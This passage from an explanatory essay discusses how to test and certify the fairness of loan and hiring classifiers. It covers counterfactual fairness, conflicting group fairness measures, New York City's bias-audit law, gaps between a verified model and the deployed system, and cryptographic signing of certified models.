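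The proof still holds despite the objection, since anyone can run a classifier twice with different entries in the sex field, but the objection affects what the result means. Suppose a hiring classifier ignores the sex field but deducts points for a degree from a women's college. It has no discriminatory pair, yet it penalizes something closely tied to being a woman.

The objection therefore damages a certificate more than a discovered pair. A classifier whose decision depends on the sex field uses a category with social meaning, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument doesn't justify that. But they don't offer a replacement that a verifier could check. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, and acknowledge that a moral theory is still needed to determine which ways of acting on that category are wrong.

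They also point out that US employment law can be broader than a causal comparison. An employer can break the law if sex was a "motivating factor" in a practice, even if other factors also motivated it. For example, an employer might use the loan rule's formula for a skills test, adding five points for sex 1 and hiring everyone who reaches 50. Sex would affect every applicant's score, but it would reverse the decision only for those who scored 45 to 49 before the bonus, and a search for discriminatory pairs counts only those reversals.

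### Letting the other features change

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, avoid holding everything else fixed by letting the features that depend on the group change with it. Given a causal model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use the person's actual features to work out what their background circumstances could be.
2. Change the group and keep those circumstances.
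3. Recalculate the features that depend on the group, and run the classifier on them.

For the postcode rule, suppose everyone has a background number from 1 to 100 that doesn't depend on ethnicity. Members of group 1 live in North if their number is at most 80, and members of group 0 if it is at most 20. An applicant from group 1 who lives in North therefore has a number from 1 to 80. If the same person were in group 0, they would live in North only if their number were at most 20, so their chance of approval would fall from 100% to 20/80, or 25%. This means the rule is not counterfactually fair.

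A different causal model gives a different figure. If the place where someone would live as a member of group 0 is unrelated to where they live now, the chance is 20%. If the members of group 0 in North are those numbered 81 to 100, the chance is zero. All three models predict that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in North, so data on ethnicity and postcodes can't show which is right. The postcode rule fails under all three, but in a closer case, whether a classifier passes could depend on the choice of model.

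Kusner and colleagues show that a classifier satisfies their property if it uses only information that group membership doesn't affect. In the first model, the bank could approve everyone with a background number up to 50, which is half of each group. But a postcode only narrows the number down to a range.

This reply answers the complaint that other features can't stay fixed when ethnicity changes, but it still treats ethnicity as a separate cause with its own arrows, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, holds that an analyst only has to be able to describe a change in the model, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the change may turn the thing being changed into something else, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

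*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) suggests avoiding modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals, which leave the causal laws intact and describe how earlier circumstances would have had to differ. Both testers and verifiers still need someone to supply the causal model, because neither can observe the postcode a person would have had in another group.

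### Group measures that conflict

A bank could avoid these questions by certifying a group measure, but it would have to choose one. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group 1 would repay a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in group 0. These shares are the groups' base rates. The table shows two possible classifiers.

| Classifier | Group | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Share of approved applicants who repay |
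|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| A | 0 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| B | 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| B | 0 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Classifier A satisfies equalized odds, but its approvals are much less reliable in group 0. Classifier B's approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan in group 1. Neither classifier satisfies demographic parity.

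No adjustment can fix this. Let p be a group's base rate, t the approval rate among those who would repay, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derives a relationship that in these terms is

approval rate among those who would default = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the left side must differ too, unless every approved applicant repays. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Suppose a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. The groups' average scores can then match both among applicants who repay and among those who default only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

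This conflict was behind a dispute about the risk-scoring software in US courts. Critics pointed to its higher rate of false flags for black defendants than for white defendants, and its maker replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

The conflict is less severe when the properties allow some tolerance. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, approvals from a classifier with classifier A's approval rates would be 80% reliable in one group and about 77% reliable in the other. The classifier would satisfy both properties with a tolerance of five points. When the base rates differ more, a bank that announces a certificate of group fairness should also name the measures that its classifier fails. The same arithmetic applies to rates that a tester measures.

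### Which people the check has to cover

Premise two raises the question of which inputs matter. One view is that only realistic people count, because a classifier can't mistreat people who don't exist, such as a married six-year-old. The opposing view is that realistic samples contain too few members of small minorities, so only a guarantee for the whole input domain protects them.

If a test of 10,000 people finds no violations, the overall violation rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. But if a minority makes up 0.5% of the population, the test includes only about 50 of its members, and the violation rate within the minority could still be as high as 5.8% at the same confidence level. A proof over the whole input space covers the minority as fully as everyone else and needs no data about them.

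The two sides can agree on a certificate for the whole input space, since it includes every realistic person, but they disagree about failures. Nearly every trained network fails somewhere in its input space, so a bank usually has to decide which inputs to leave out. Using feature ranges from the training data is risky because it excludes unusual people along with impossible ones. If the oldest person in the data is 75, the certificate doesn't cover an applicant of 80. Domain constraints that rule out only impossible combinations are more precise. For group fairness, using the whole input space isn't an option, because approval rates depend on the population.

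A tester who finds a violating pair needs to show only that both members of the pair could exist. If the tester finds no violations, premise two must be stronger, because the sample must also represent the people the bank cares about.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest rate to get an impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The data must come from actual use of the tool, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit.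 The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that auditors can't use inferred race or sex, and that the law requires no action when results are bad, although other discrimination laws still apply. Enforcement began in July 2023, and DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no change to the rules for the year to June 2027. The law therefore requires auditors to measure group rates, but not to search for discriminatory pairs or prove any property of the tool.

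An example in the city's rules shows the problem with small groups. Among 2,571 imaginary applicants, Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest impact ratio of any combination of sex and race, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. No other combination has a ratio below 0.8, but auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this one makes up 0.7%. They would still have to justify the omission and report the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

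### The model in the proof and the system in use

Premise three can fail even if the proof is correct, because a certificate applies only to the system that the verifier's formulas describe.

Rounding creates the smallest gap. Many networks pass their final score z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and approve if the result is at least 0.5. In exact arithmetic this is the same as approving if z ≥ 0, so a verifier can leave the sigmoid out. Suppose z is −0.000000001 for one sex and −0.000001 for the other. The verifier correctly counts both as refusals. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the first sigmoid result rounds to exactly 0.5, so the program approves that applicant. The second is about 0.4999998, so the program refuses. A bank could send cases this close to the cutoff to a human reviewer.

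Companies often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this makes larger changes. A network may ignore sex only because two effects cancel. For example, sex might contribute 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 through one neuron and 0.36 × (−1) = −0.36 through another. After rounding each weight to one decimal place, the contributions are 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, so sex now has an effect of −0.1. The verifier should therefore analyze the compressed network.

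Preprocessing can make decisions depend on a protected attribute that the classifier never sees. Suppose a certified rule approves everyone with an income of at least 50, and the bank's software replaces a missing income with the average for the applicant's sex, 44 or 52. Two applicants who differ only in sex and leave the field blank then get different decisions. The whole system therefore has a discriminatory pair, even though the rule has none. Including the preprocessing code in the proof would reveal the problem.

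Changing the cutoff later can have the same effect. For example, a score might equal income minus 50, plus a bonus of 5 for applicants of sex 1 who earn at least 60. With a cutoff of zero, the bonus changes no decisions. If the bank raises the cutoff to 15, applicants of sex 1 need an income of 60 and applicants of sex 0 need 65, which creates five discriminatory pairs. A proof that the scores are equal would remain valid for any cutoff, but equal scores are a stricter requirement.

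Retraining changes a classifier's weights, so a certificate for the old weights no longer applies. The New York rules require a new audit after one year but not when a vendor retrains its tool.

Finally, people may not follow the classifier's advice. Suppose a classifier recommends approving 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Loan officers then approve 20 of the men and five of the women it rejected. The bank ends up approving 80% of the men and 65% of the women, even though the classifier recommended approval at the same rate for both. Soremekun and colleagues list the need for methods that take people and institutions into account among the field's open problems.

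Testing avoids some of these gaps. A tester who submits complete applications to the live system tests its rounding, preprocessing and current threshold without having to describe them. But the result goes out of date when the bank retrains the classifier or changes the threshold. It covers the loan officers' final decisions only if the tester waits for them, and officers who see the same application twice may notice. New York's audits can include human decisions, because an employer may count the candidates it moved forward after using the tool.

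### Tying a certificate to one model

Cryptography can prevent a bank from getting one model certified and using another. The signed fingerprint in Segal and colleagues' scheme, mentioned earlier, works as follows:

1. The regulator publishes a key that anyone can use to check its signature.
2. The bank and the regulator run the fairness test as a secure computation, a procedure in which each side supplies data without revealing them to the other.
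3. If the model passes, the regulator signs its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model.
4. When a customer applies, the bank and the customer compute the decision together in the same way. The computation also checks that the model has a signed fingerprint, and the customer rejects the result if it doesn't.

The bank can't swap models because finding a second model with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Retraining changes the fingerprint, so the bank needs a new signature each time. The scheme is designed to withstand a bank that cheats in any way it can, but it assumes that the regulator and the customer follow the procedure.

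Secure computation is slow. Segal and colleagues wrote in 2021 that one approach, fully homomorphic encryption, could handle at most a few hundred elementary logical operations per second. Another approach, secure multiparty computation, was much faster but required more communication between the parties.

The scheme deals with only part of premise three. The fingerprint doesn't cover software that fills in missing incomes before the secure computation starts, or a loan officer who overrules the result afterwards. The signature also doesn't help establish the first two premises, since the regulator still has to choose a group measure and collect suitable test data.
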